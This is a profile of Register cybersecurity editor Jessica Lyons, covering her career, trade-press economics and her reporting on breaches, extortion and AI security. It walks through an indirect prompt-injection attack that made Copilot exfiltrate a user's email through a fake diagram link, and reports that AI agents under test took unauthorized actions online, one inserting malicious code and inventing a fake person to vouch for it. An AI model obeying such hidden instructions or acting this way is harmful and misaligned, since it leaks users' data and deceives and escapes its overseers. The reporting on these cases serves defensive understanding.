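# Jessica Lyons (Jessica Lyons Hardcastle): a career in journalism, from California weeklies to cybersecurity editor of The Register

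## From local weeklies to networking trade journalism, 1998 to 2022

Jessica Lyons has been cybersecurity editor of The Register, a technology news site written largely for people who run organizations' computer systems, since March 2022. Before joining The Register, she worked in journalism for more than two decades, first at local newspapers in California, then as a freelancer writing about clean technology, and then at SDxCentral, a news site about computer networks. Earlier in her career she wrote as Jessica Lyons Hardcastle.

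The Register and SDxCentral are trade publications, written for people who work in a particular industry. A general newspaper might report a flaw in a firewall (a device or program that filters network traffic) if the flaw closed a hospital. A trade site will report it regardless, with the affected versions and the status of the fix, because some of its readers have to install the fix. These readers also help decide what their employers buy, so vendors pay to reach them, which often lets trade publications be free to read.

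Situation Publishing (2022), The Register's publisher, closed its announcement of Lyons's appointment by offering technology companies display advertising, live events, "demand generation" (finding likely buyers for a product) and account-based marketing (aiming advertising at particular companies a seller hopes to win as customers). A trade reporter may therefore be writing about the same companies whose marketing budgets help pay for the newsroom. This doesn't mean that advertisers dictate the articles. The publication also has an incentive to be critical, because an engineer who buys a bad product after reading a soft article about it has good reason not to come back.

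### California weeklies and clean technology

Lyons was in Santa Clara University's class of 1998, according to the university's Santa Clara Magazine. Her first jobs in journalism were at alternative weeklies in California, where such papers are usually free, funded by local advertising, and combine arts listings with longer, more opinionated reporting than daily newspapers run. She covered subjects including state politics, crime and the environment. Situation Publishing did not name the weeklies, and several people share the name Jessica Lyons, so a byline alone is weak evidence that an old newspaper article is hers.

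The dates for this period are approximate. She had worked in journalism for "more than two decades" by March 2022, so she started no later than early 2002, within about four years of graduating. She moved into business reporting in 2009, after roughly seven years or more in journalism.

After that move she worked as a freelance editor and writer on clean technology, a loose term for products, such as solar panels, that cut pollution or the use of energy and raw materials. Situation Publishing listed three of the publications she worked for: Silicon Valley Business Journal, a regional business publication; Solar Novus Today, a trade publication for the solar industry; and Environment + Energy Leader, a trade publication for people who manage energy use and environmental matters inside companies.

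Lyons had already covered the environment for the weeklies, so the audience changed more than the subject. A weekly's readers might want to know what a solar farm would do to the land around it. People in the solar business also need to know what the panels cost and whether the manufacturer can deliver them. A solar publication's likely advertisers are the companies it covers, whereas a weekly sells space to local restaurants and music venues, which its political reporters seldom write about.

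### SDxCentral and software-defined networking

Lyons joined SDxCentral in 2017 as a senior editor and later became managing editor. The site originally specialized in software-defined networking (the "SD" in its name stands for "software-defined").

Each switch or router in a network has two jobs. It determines where a piece of data should go next, and it sends the data there. In a conventional network, each device does the first job using settings that engineers have entered on that device, so a company with 500 switches may have to make the same change 500 times. Software-defined networking moves the first job to a central program called the controller. An engineer specifies once what the network should do, and the controller translates that into rules for each device and sends them out. The devices then forward data according to those rules.

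Anyone who writes about this for long usually has to write about security too. A company might want its payroll servers to accept connections only from the finance department. That rule is a networking matter because it controls where data may travel, but it also keeps an intruder who has broken into a salesperson's laptop away from the payroll. The controller is also a risk, because anyone who takes it over can redirect or cut off traffic across the whole network, so a reporter covering a new one has to ask who can log in to it as well as how fast it is.

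Cloud computing raised a related problem. Much of it runs on virtual machines, which are software imitations of computers. Staff can create a virtual machine in minutes, but buying and installing a physical firewall takes far longer. One physical server can also run many virtual machines, and these can exchange data with each other without it ever reaching a firewall at the edge of the network.

An April 2016 post in *NSX*, a section of Palo Alto Networks' blog, discusses this difficulty. It lists the need to deploy security as quickly as new virtual machines among several barriers to protecting a private cloud, meaning a cloud that serves a single organization. The security company proposed combining its VM-Series, a firewall that itself runs as a virtual machine, with NSX, VMware's network software. The mismatch in speed was real, but Palo Alto Networks also had a product to sell. Trade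 reporters constantly encounter genuine problems described by companies selling the remedy, and have to judge the problem and the remedy separately.

At SDxCentral, Lyons covered subjects including cloud computing, networking and data centers. Her colleagues' headlines give some sense of the site's daily news in those years. SDxCentral's *Carl Weinschenk* page lists a March 8, 2019 article on Microsoft's bet on the cloud and one from the day before on upgrades at Akamai, which delivers web content from servers close to its users. SDxCentral's *Matt Hamblen* page lists two more from the same days, one on Cisco's hopes for combining 5G mobile networks with a new generation of Wi-Fi and one on an agreement between the telecommunications companies Syniverse and Tata. All four headlines name a company that sells technology, which fits a site whose readers follow suppliers closely, though four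 headlines are a tiny sample.

While at SDxCentral, Lyons narrowed her coverage to cybersecurity, according to Situation Publishing, which gave no date for the change. By the time she joined The Register, she was covering security full-time and had spent several years reporting on networks and data centers.

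## Cybersecurity editor at The Register, from March 2022

The Register started in London in 1994 as an email newsletter and became a daily news site in 1998. Its slogan, "Biting the hand that feeds IT," is a joke about being rude to the industry that buys its advertising. Its owner, the London company Situation Publishing, also runs smaller titles on supercomputing, data storage and software development. *Tech editor warns* (Ponsford, 2017), an interview with The Register's co-owner Drew Cullen, put the staff at 22 journalists in three countries, so having an editor for a single subject is a fairly large commitment.

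Situation Publishing announced Lyons's appointment as cybersecurity editor on March 8, 2022. Chris Williams, then editor in chief, said she would set the direction of the security coverage, and Lyons said she looked forward to expanding it and the team. She also complained about the hype around each new "buzzy acronym" and said she couldn't wait to "cut through the marketing buzz." Security companies sell their products under a changing set of acronyms (EDR, XDR and SASE were all common in 2022), and buyers need to know whether the latest one is just a new name for an old product.

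The same announcement ended with a pitch to advertisers, in which Situation Publishing offered to help technology companies "shape and deliver against their marketing objectives." The company hired Lyons to cut through marketing, but it also sells marketing services. We can't tell from this whether sales staff see articles before publication, or whether Lyons has ever softened one.

Cullen told Ponsford that Situation Publishing took in £6.5 million in 2016 and expected £8 million in 2017. A third came from display advertising and a third from lead generation, which Ponsford defined as selling data about readers to companies that want to sell them things. The rest came from events and native advertising (paid material that resembles journalism). The proportions may have changed by the time Lyons arrived five years later. But if lead generation still mattered, a security editor who attracted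 readers with security budgets would be valuable to the sales staff even if she never spoke to them. Lyons said she wanted to help make The Register the top source of security news for "enterprise IT leaders."

Cullen also told Ponsford that two large companies were blacklisting The Register at the time, and that a publication that changes its articles under advertiser pressure loses its readers. Gorkana's *The Register* describes a briefing for public relations staff at which he said that the site's country editors choose the stories and the company shields them from marketing pressure. In a separate interview, he told Gorkana that the site takes no contributed articles, meaning pieces that outsiders, often vendors' employees, write for free. An owner would say most of this whether or not it was true, and Cullen didn't name the two companies. The rule on contributed articles is easier to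 check, because readers can see who wrote each article.

Lyons is called cybersecurity editor in the 2022 announcement, her 2025 Bluesky profile and *Inside the Media Mind of Jessica Lyons* (2026), a CyberWire podcast interview, although much of the work she posts about would suit a senior security reporter. By May 2025 she was using the shorter form of her name on Bluesky. She told the podcast's hosts that she had covered security for about a dozen years. She also said she took up the beat at her previous publication because she was new and nobody else wanted it. She joined SDxCentral in 2017, so she had covered security for about nine years at most.

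### What she covers

Between October 1 and November 21, 2025, Lyons linked to 22 Register articles on Bluesky. She chose which articles to promote, so they may not reflect her full output. Seven were about stolen data or extortion. One of these covered US prosecutors' charges that a ransomware negotiator and an incident response manager, whose jobs were to help victims, had carried out ransomware attacks themselves. Another covered the payments company Checkout.com, which refused to pay its extortionists and donated the amount they demanded to cybercrime research.

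She wrote several stories about state-backed hacking, including one on a Chinese accusation that the US National Security Agency had attacked China's national time service. She also reported that the US Air Force was investigating a "privacy-related issue" amid reports of a breach involving Microsoft's SharePoint software, and that the Pentagon was cutting back its cybersecurity training. Her stories on software flaws included one about an unpatched bug that could crash many web browsers within seconds and another about LED Halloween masks that a stranger nearby could hijack.

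Microsoft, Salesforce and the security company F5, which all sell to The Register's readers, got unflattering coverage in those weeks. This is some evidence of independence, though other sites were also reporting the Salesforce and F5 breaches, and leaving them out would have looked odd. The browser bug and the Air Force investigation, which Lyons presented as exclusives, are a better test, since nobody would have noticed if The Register had not covered them.

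### The F5 intrusion

F5's BIG-IP products sit in front of an organization's applications, controlling access and keeping them available. *Threat Brief*, from Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, lists government agencies and Fortune 500 companies among BIG-IP's users. On October 15, 2025, Lyons reported that government-backed hackers had stolen BIG-IP source code, details of flaws that F5 hadn't yet made public, and configuration data belonging to a "small percentage" of customers. Source code makes new flaws easier to find, and with the unpublished details the thieves would already know about some.

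Her source was F5, the victim. The company also reported the theft to the US securities regulator that day. SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025) reports from the filing that F5 detected the breach on August 9 and that the intruders had had long-term access. F5 therefore disclosed the breach 67 days after detecting it. The filing is also the company's own account, but a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors.

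The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed in an emergency directive that a state-affiliated attacker had taken source code and vulnerability information and could use the code to attack F5's products, according to Lockheed Martin's *Mitigate Risk of Compromise on F5 Devices* (2025). In a follow-up on October 16, Lyons reported that federal agencies had seven days to install F5's fixes. She also reported that a CISA official had used the warning to blame Democrats for the government shutdown then under way.

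The attackers' identity was less certain. In her October 16 post Lyons called them "unidentified." Bloomberg's sources said they were from China, but Reuters couldn't immediately verify that, as TechRepublic's *F5 Hit by 'Nation-State' Cyberattack* noted. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *F5 Security Incident* later reported that the attack had been attributed to a China-based espionage group and that outside reviews had found no evidence of tampering with F5's code. The Register's headline on the first story put "Highly sophisticated" in quotation marks, which was sensible because a security company whose source code has been stolen has a motive to describe the attackers as highly skilled.

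### ShinyHunters and the Gainsight breach

ShinyHunters is a criminal group that steals data and demands money to keep it private. In November 2025 it claimed responsibility for a breach involving Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage customer relationships. Many of Gainsight's clients connect the software to Salesforce, where they store customer records. The connection uses OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one program into another without anyone typing a password. A thief with a copy of a token can also get in, and the activity may look like normal traffic.

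Lyons's November 20 story about it quoted Austin Larsen, a Google analyst, who thought ShinyHunters was the likely culprit and knew of more than 200 "potentially affected" Salesforce instances (an instance is one customer's separate system). The next day she had an exclusive with the group, which told The Register, "We've had access to Gainsight for nearly 3 months."

That would put the start in late August. Gainsight's *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks* gives later dates. It says someone tested about 250 tokens in bulk on October 22, then used the working ones to reach customers' Salesforce systems between November 16 and 19. FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, gives a longer period of unauthorized access, from October 23 to November 19, citing Salesforce. Gainsight hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, to investigate. Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation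 Summary* reports no evidence of an active intruder in Gainsight's logs, which went back a year, to well before August.

But the group's claim had some basis. On November 20, someone claiming to be the attacker emailed Mandiant a file of 285 Salesforce tokens that belonged to the Gainsight connection and dated from October 2017 to August 2023. The sender could have held those tokens for three months, or for two years, before trying them. Gainsight never found out where they came from. ShinyHunters said it got in with credentials from an earlier attack on Salesloft, another company whose software connects to Salesforce, according to Hackread's *ShinyHunters Breach Gainsight Apps on Salesforce, Claim Data from 1000 Firms*. That attack took place in August 2025, which fits the "nearly 3 months" but doesn't explain why none of the tokens was less than two years old.

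There is good evidence that somebody had keys to Gainsight's customers' data, but the investigation found none that anyone was inside Gainsight's own systems for three months. Gainsight paid the investigators, published the results and obviously preferred this answer, but it admitted that it couldn't rule out an older leak from its own systems.

The number of victims is harder to pin down, partly because people were counting different things.

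| Source of the figure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters, via Hackread | almost 1,000 | organizations, in the Salesloft and Gainsight thefts together |
| Google's Larsen, via Lyons | more than 200 | Salesforce instances "potentially affected" |
| Gainsight | 285 | tokens in the file sent to Mandiant |
| Gainsight's chief executive | "a handful" | customers known to have had data affected |

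The last figure comes from Gainsight's *Supporting Our Customers and Community* (2025), a statement from late November, when the investigation was continuing. Cybersecurity Dive compared it with the 200 cases and concluded that it wasn't clear how to reconcile them. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes mass theft of customer records from "multiple" Salesforce instances using methods associated with the group, but gives no total.

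In her November 21 post, Lyons wrote that the breach had let the thieves take data from "hundreds more Salesforce customers." The day before, her own source had described only instances that the thieves might have entered. Nobody other than the thieves had confirmed that hundreds of customers lost data.

Reporters still have good reasons to quote criminals, who sometimes know more than the victim does or will admit. In this case, someone using the attackers' name did have the tokens. Companies can also be slow to tell the public. The same week, Lyons reported a security researcher's complaint that he had held evidence of stolen Coinbase customer data for four months.

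Publicity is useful to an extortionist. According to Hackread, ShinyHunters was threatening to open a new leak site unless Salesforce negotiated, and the threat works better if customers believe the group has robbed hundreds of companies. The group also boasted to The Register that it had compromised other OAuth apps. Readers can't check that claim, but it will worry anyone responsible for a Salesforce system.

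Quoting a boast tells readers who made it but does little to help them judge whether it's true, so they also need another source. Lyons had Larsen as a second source for the attribution, though he wasn't a complete outsider, because Mandiant belongs to the same part of Google and had just started working for Gainsight. The evidence needed to check the claim about the three months didn't exist until Mandiant finished in December.

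### Esra'a Al Shafei and the spyware trade

On November 12, 2025, Lyons posted an interview with Esra'a Al Shafei, a digital rights activist and Mozilla fellow. More than a decade earlier, Al Shafei had found FinFisher, commercial spyware sold to governments, on her device. Al Shafei now investigates the companies that supply surveillance technology, along with their customers and investors.

Al Shafei was the source and spoke under her own name. Her account of the infection is first-hand, but independent confirmation would require a technical examination of the device, which can identify spyware by the files it leaves and the servers it contacts. Her findings about the trade are easier for others to test, because companies leave records of their owners, investors and contracts.

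### How she reports

In spring 2026, Lyons described some of her methods to CyberWire before an audience of public relations and marketing people at the RSA Conference, a large annual security industry event in San Francisco. She estimated that about 75% of her work is breaking news and 25% is longer, planned features. The features often start with a pattern she notices in the daily stories, and she puts them off when the news gets busy. When she covers a familiar type of attack, she looks for specific details, such as what the fraudulent email offered and who fell for it. She also tries to show how attacks harm people, and gave the example of stolen photographs of cancer patients.

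She prefers phone calls to written answers, which legal and marketing departments tend to edit and which AI may have written. She wants to talk to heads of security, technical staff and people who track hacking groups, and isn't interested in product managers. This keeps out the most obvious sales talk, but she still quotes vendors. Larsen works for Google, and several of her other sources that autumn worked for companies that sell security or cloud services. These companies often have data that nobody else has, and their researchers are usually more candid than their salespeople, but a quotation in The Register is still good publicity for the employer.

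She also likes sources with a military or FBI background. They know how investigations work, but they may share assumptions about what governments should do. When asked about a more aggressive US approach to foreign hackers, Lyons said everybody she had spoken to was "pretty on board." She might have heard more objections if she had spent the week with people like Al Shafei.

Apart from her podcast appearance, she was at the conference as a reporter. She starts planning for it in January and finds one-on-one conversations most useful, because people are less guarded in person than on the phone. On the day of the podcast she had interviewed Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, and heard a talk by Rob Joyce, who used to run cybersecurity at the National Security Agency. She told the audience she was still surprised by how often attackers succeed just by phoning a company and pretending to be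 an employee. Microsoft describes a similar trick in the Salesforce thefts that began in mid-2025, in which callers posed as IT support and persuaded employees to approve a malicious app.

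## AI in the security coverage, 2022 to 2026

Two of the 22 Register articles that Lyons promoted on Bluesky between October 1 and November 21, 2025 were chiefly about AI systems. The first, posted on October 24, was about a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The second, posted on November 18, was about criminals hijacking computers that run AI software. Her October 29 exclusive about the browser-crashing bug is less clearly an AI story. The bug affected the AI browser Atlas, but it was unrelated to AI and came from Chromium, code that Atlas shares with Microsoft's Edge and several other browsers.

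That makes 9% of the articles, or 14% with the browser bug, compared with 32% for stolen data and extortion. These percentages are very rough. Even with a random sample of 22 of her articles, the true share of AI stories could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 29%, and people don't promote their work at random. The count also relies on her posts and the headlines, so it would miss an article on phishing that was half about AI-written emails.

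On the day of the Copilot post, Lyons shared The Register's advertisement for a US reporter to focus on cloud providers, software as a service "and/or AI." She may have written little about AI partly because colleagues were covering it.

In a security story, an attacker may target an AI system or use AI to attack something else. An AI agent can also do damage without an attacker, because it misunderstood its task or had more access than it needed. The Copilot flaw allowed an attack on an AI system. The botnet (a network of hijacked computers) attacked the machines that run AI systems, and its operators probably used AI to write some of their code. None of the 22 articles was mainly about an agent causing harm by itself.

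### The Copilot flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot can summarize documents and search a user's email within Microsoft's office software. Security researcher Adam Logue found a way to make it leak that email through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker directs an AI system by hiding instructions in material it reads.

The technique works because a language model receives the user's request and the document as text, and can't reliably tell which text to obey. To help, developers label each passage with its origin. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects prompt-injection cases on a blog, describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that a model can give more weight to a passage's style than to its label. The model may therefore mistake an outsider's text for its own notes if the text imitates them.

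In Logue's attack, the victim asks Copilot to summarize an Excel file that the attacker has prepared. Instructions in white text across several sheets lead Copilot away from the summary in stages, according to Cybersecurity News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. Copilot fetches the victim's recent emails and converts them into a string of letters and digits. It then draws a diagram with Mermaid, a tool that turns written descriptions into charts. The diagram contains a fake login button whose link includes the encoded emails, according to a summary of Logue's post on the programmers' site daily.dev. If the victim clicks the button, the emails go to the attacker's server.

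The attack depended on Copilot being able to read private email, read a stranger's file, and produce a link to the outside world. Microsoft restricted the last ability by making the diagrams non-interactive. Logue had reported the flaw on August 15, 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by September 26, about four weeks before Lyons's article. Logue was demonstrating a flaw, so there is no victim count to compare with that of the Gainsight breach. Copilot users were at risk if they summarized an unfamiliar spreadsheet and then clicked on the result.

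Logue got no reward because Microsoft's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who report flaws, didn't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot at the time. Microsoft now lists the product as eligible. Excluding it was a strange choice, because the assistant has access to company email and researchers who can't expect payment have less reason to look for flaws or report them privately.

The subheading on Lyons's article said that Microsoft had fixed "this particular" injection flaw, and the careful wording proved apt as more flaws were reported. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a write-up of a conference talk, describes a later chain of Copilot flaws, since patched, that could leak data and tamper with the assistant's long-term memory. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy described hidden instructions that Copilot for Word could copy from one document into the next, which might then infect others.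 Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, and Willison reported that no available fix covered the whole class of attack.

There is also evidence that injection is getting harder. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Anthropic commissioned a test of three Claude models running with an automatic screen on their actions, and none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. Willison found this encouraging but wanted more independent confirmation. By late August 2026 the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported an attack on the same coding tool that worked about 80% of the time, though it relied on a malicious download rather than on Claude obeying a hidden instruction. Both failed efforts targeted Anthropic's models, so a company can infer little from them about how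 well Copilot would resist injection.

### The Ray botnet

Ray is open-source software that divides AI work among a cluster of machines. Users submit code as jobs, and Ray runs them on whichever machines are free. The interface for submitting jobs didn't require a password. That is tolerable on a private network that only colleagues can reach, but if the interface is on the open internet, anyone who finds it can run code on the cluster.

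In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), researchers at the security company Oligo, reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that criminals were doing this around the world. The attackers submitted a job to an exposed cluster and used Ray's own scheduling to put their software on every machine in it. Hijacked clusters searched for other exposed clusters and attacked them, so the botnet spread without much help. The software mined cryptocurrency, which takes a lot of expensive computing power. It used only about 60% of a cluster's processors to avoid attention, and removed rival criminals' mining programs.

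One hijacked cluster had more than 1,000 machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The intruders also found database passwords on some systems, and through one server they could have taken 240 gigabytes of a company's source code, AI models and data.

The code-hosting site GitLab removed the attackers' account on November 5 after Oligo reported it. The attackers had moved to GitHub by November 10. GitHub blocked them on November 17, but they were back with a new account within two hours.

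Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first investigation. Some were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed that only "a portion" of the total were vulnerable or already compromised. Lumelsky told Lyons that the attackers had reached every Ray server the researchers inspected by hand, but her post didn't give the number inspected, so readers can't judge how widespread the attacks were.

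Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, has long disputed that this is a vulnerability. In its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company said it had fixed four of five reported problems, which it called bugs because of what Ray is designed to do. The US government's National Vulnerability Database marks the remaining one as "disputed." Its entry, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), records Anyscale's position that Ray is only for strictly controlled networks and lists an option in version 2.52.0 and later to require a token, a kind of password.

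They have to switch that protection on themselves. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records that a separate vulnerability report about this was rejected, partly on the grounds that it didn't identify a valid flaw under the vendor's own security model. Anyscale fairly points out that Ray is meant to run other people's code and that its instructions warn against exposing it. But many users plainly don't follow those instructions. Requiring a password by default would protect them, though it would somewhat inconvenience everyone else. The dispute also matters in practice to The Register's readers, because a company that relies on installing the latest version to stay safe could still leave its cluster open.

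Lumelsky and Elbaz thought a language model had written much of the attack code, because it contained tidy explanatory comments and pointless status messages that a criminal would be unlikely to bother with. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on style, and a person could have written or copied some of the code. AI's role also matters less than it might seem, because the attackers could have got in without it. They used an unprotected interface and methods that other people had already published.

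Oligo promoted the research with the phrase "use of AI to attack AI," and The Register's subheading was "Using AI to attack AI." Oligo sells software that detects this sort of intrusion, and its report ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. Lyons had joined The Register promising to cut through marketing buzz, but some of it got into this subheading, although an editor may have written it. The attack was real and worth reporting. "Criminals find servers with no password" would have drawn fewer clicks but described it more accurately.

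### AI agents and the events of 2026

In January 2026 Lyons interviewed Wendi Whitmore, chief security officer of Palo Alto Networks, about AI agents, according to *AI Agents Are an Emerging Insider Risk Companies Can’t Ignore* (2026) in Today's General Counsel. Whitmore argued that an agent with access to a company's systems is in much the same position as an employee and can do the same kinds of damage. She said companies were under pressure to adopt agents faster than their security staff could review them.

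Whitmore also saw uses for agents in defense, where there aren't enough skilled people. Some already sort security alerts, and later ones may close alerts without asking anyone. An attacker might use prompt injection to make such an agent close the alert about the attack. The agent could also close a genuine alert by mistake. Limiting its permissions helps in both cases, whereas better detection of hidden instructions helps only in the first. Palo Alto Networks gains if customers decide that every agent needs guarding, but the argument for limiting permissions doesn't depend on buying its products.

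Several events pushed AI up the security industry's agenda in 2026, whether or not Lyons covered them. At the RSA Conference that spring, agents were a pervasive topic, according to Forrester's *RSAC 2026* (2026), though the research firm thought vendors had simply added them to advice that could have dated from 2006. In April, the prospect of attackers using models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos led security chiefs to produce a strategy paper over a weekend. The training organization SANS credited 250 of them as co-authors. What seems to be another SANS account of the same paper lists far fewer authors, including Jen Easterly and Rob Joyce, and more plausibly describes the 250 as reviewers. In July, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing took unauthorized action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts, as Willison recounted. In the worst case, one tried to insert malicious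 code into a real software project and invented a second person to vouch for it. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off safeguards against hacking, and it knew of no resulting harm. By November, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) had examined the software flaws that companies disclosed around the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, and checked that a change in Chinese disclosure policy couldn't explain the results.

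It's unclear how much Lyons wrote about AI from 2022 to 2024, so there is no baseline for judging whether her coverage grew. One interview and two Bluesky posts show that she was covering AI before the alarm over Mythos, but not that it had become her main subject.

### Lyons's own views

In the CyberWire interview, Lyons described the RSA Conference as "all agentic AI all the time" and said the subject had come up in all her conversations. She hadn't yet been to the vendors' exhibition floor.

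When an audience member asked what had changed during her time on the beat, she said that attackers mostly use the same techniques with "a new slant." They still send phishing emails, but these may now involve AI, much as break-ins moved from companies' own computers to the cloud. She made a similar point about the old trick of phoning a help desk and pretending to be an employee. AI can speed up the criminals' research on the company and suggest what to say next.

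This describes the Ray botnet well, since leaving a powerful system open to the internet is a very old mistake, but it fits the Copilot flaw less well. Criminals have long hidden malicious programs in spreadsheets, but a company can stop those programs from running and still use the spreadsheet. Copilot has to read the text that contains the attack to summarize it.

Lyons said AI models had improved "exponentially in the last three to six months" and found it "kind of mind boggling" to imagine another year of progress. She gave no measurements and probably meant "exponentially" in the everyday sense of very fast. She expected the next conference to feature even more AI but wasn't sure what form it would take.

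Lyons was more cautious about whether AI can write exploit code, which takes advantage of software flaws. She attributed that claim to Joyce, the former National Security Agency official, who told her in a 2025 interview that AI would soon be able to do it and said in his 2026 talk that it already could. She found the change interesting but didn't say whether she agreed with him.
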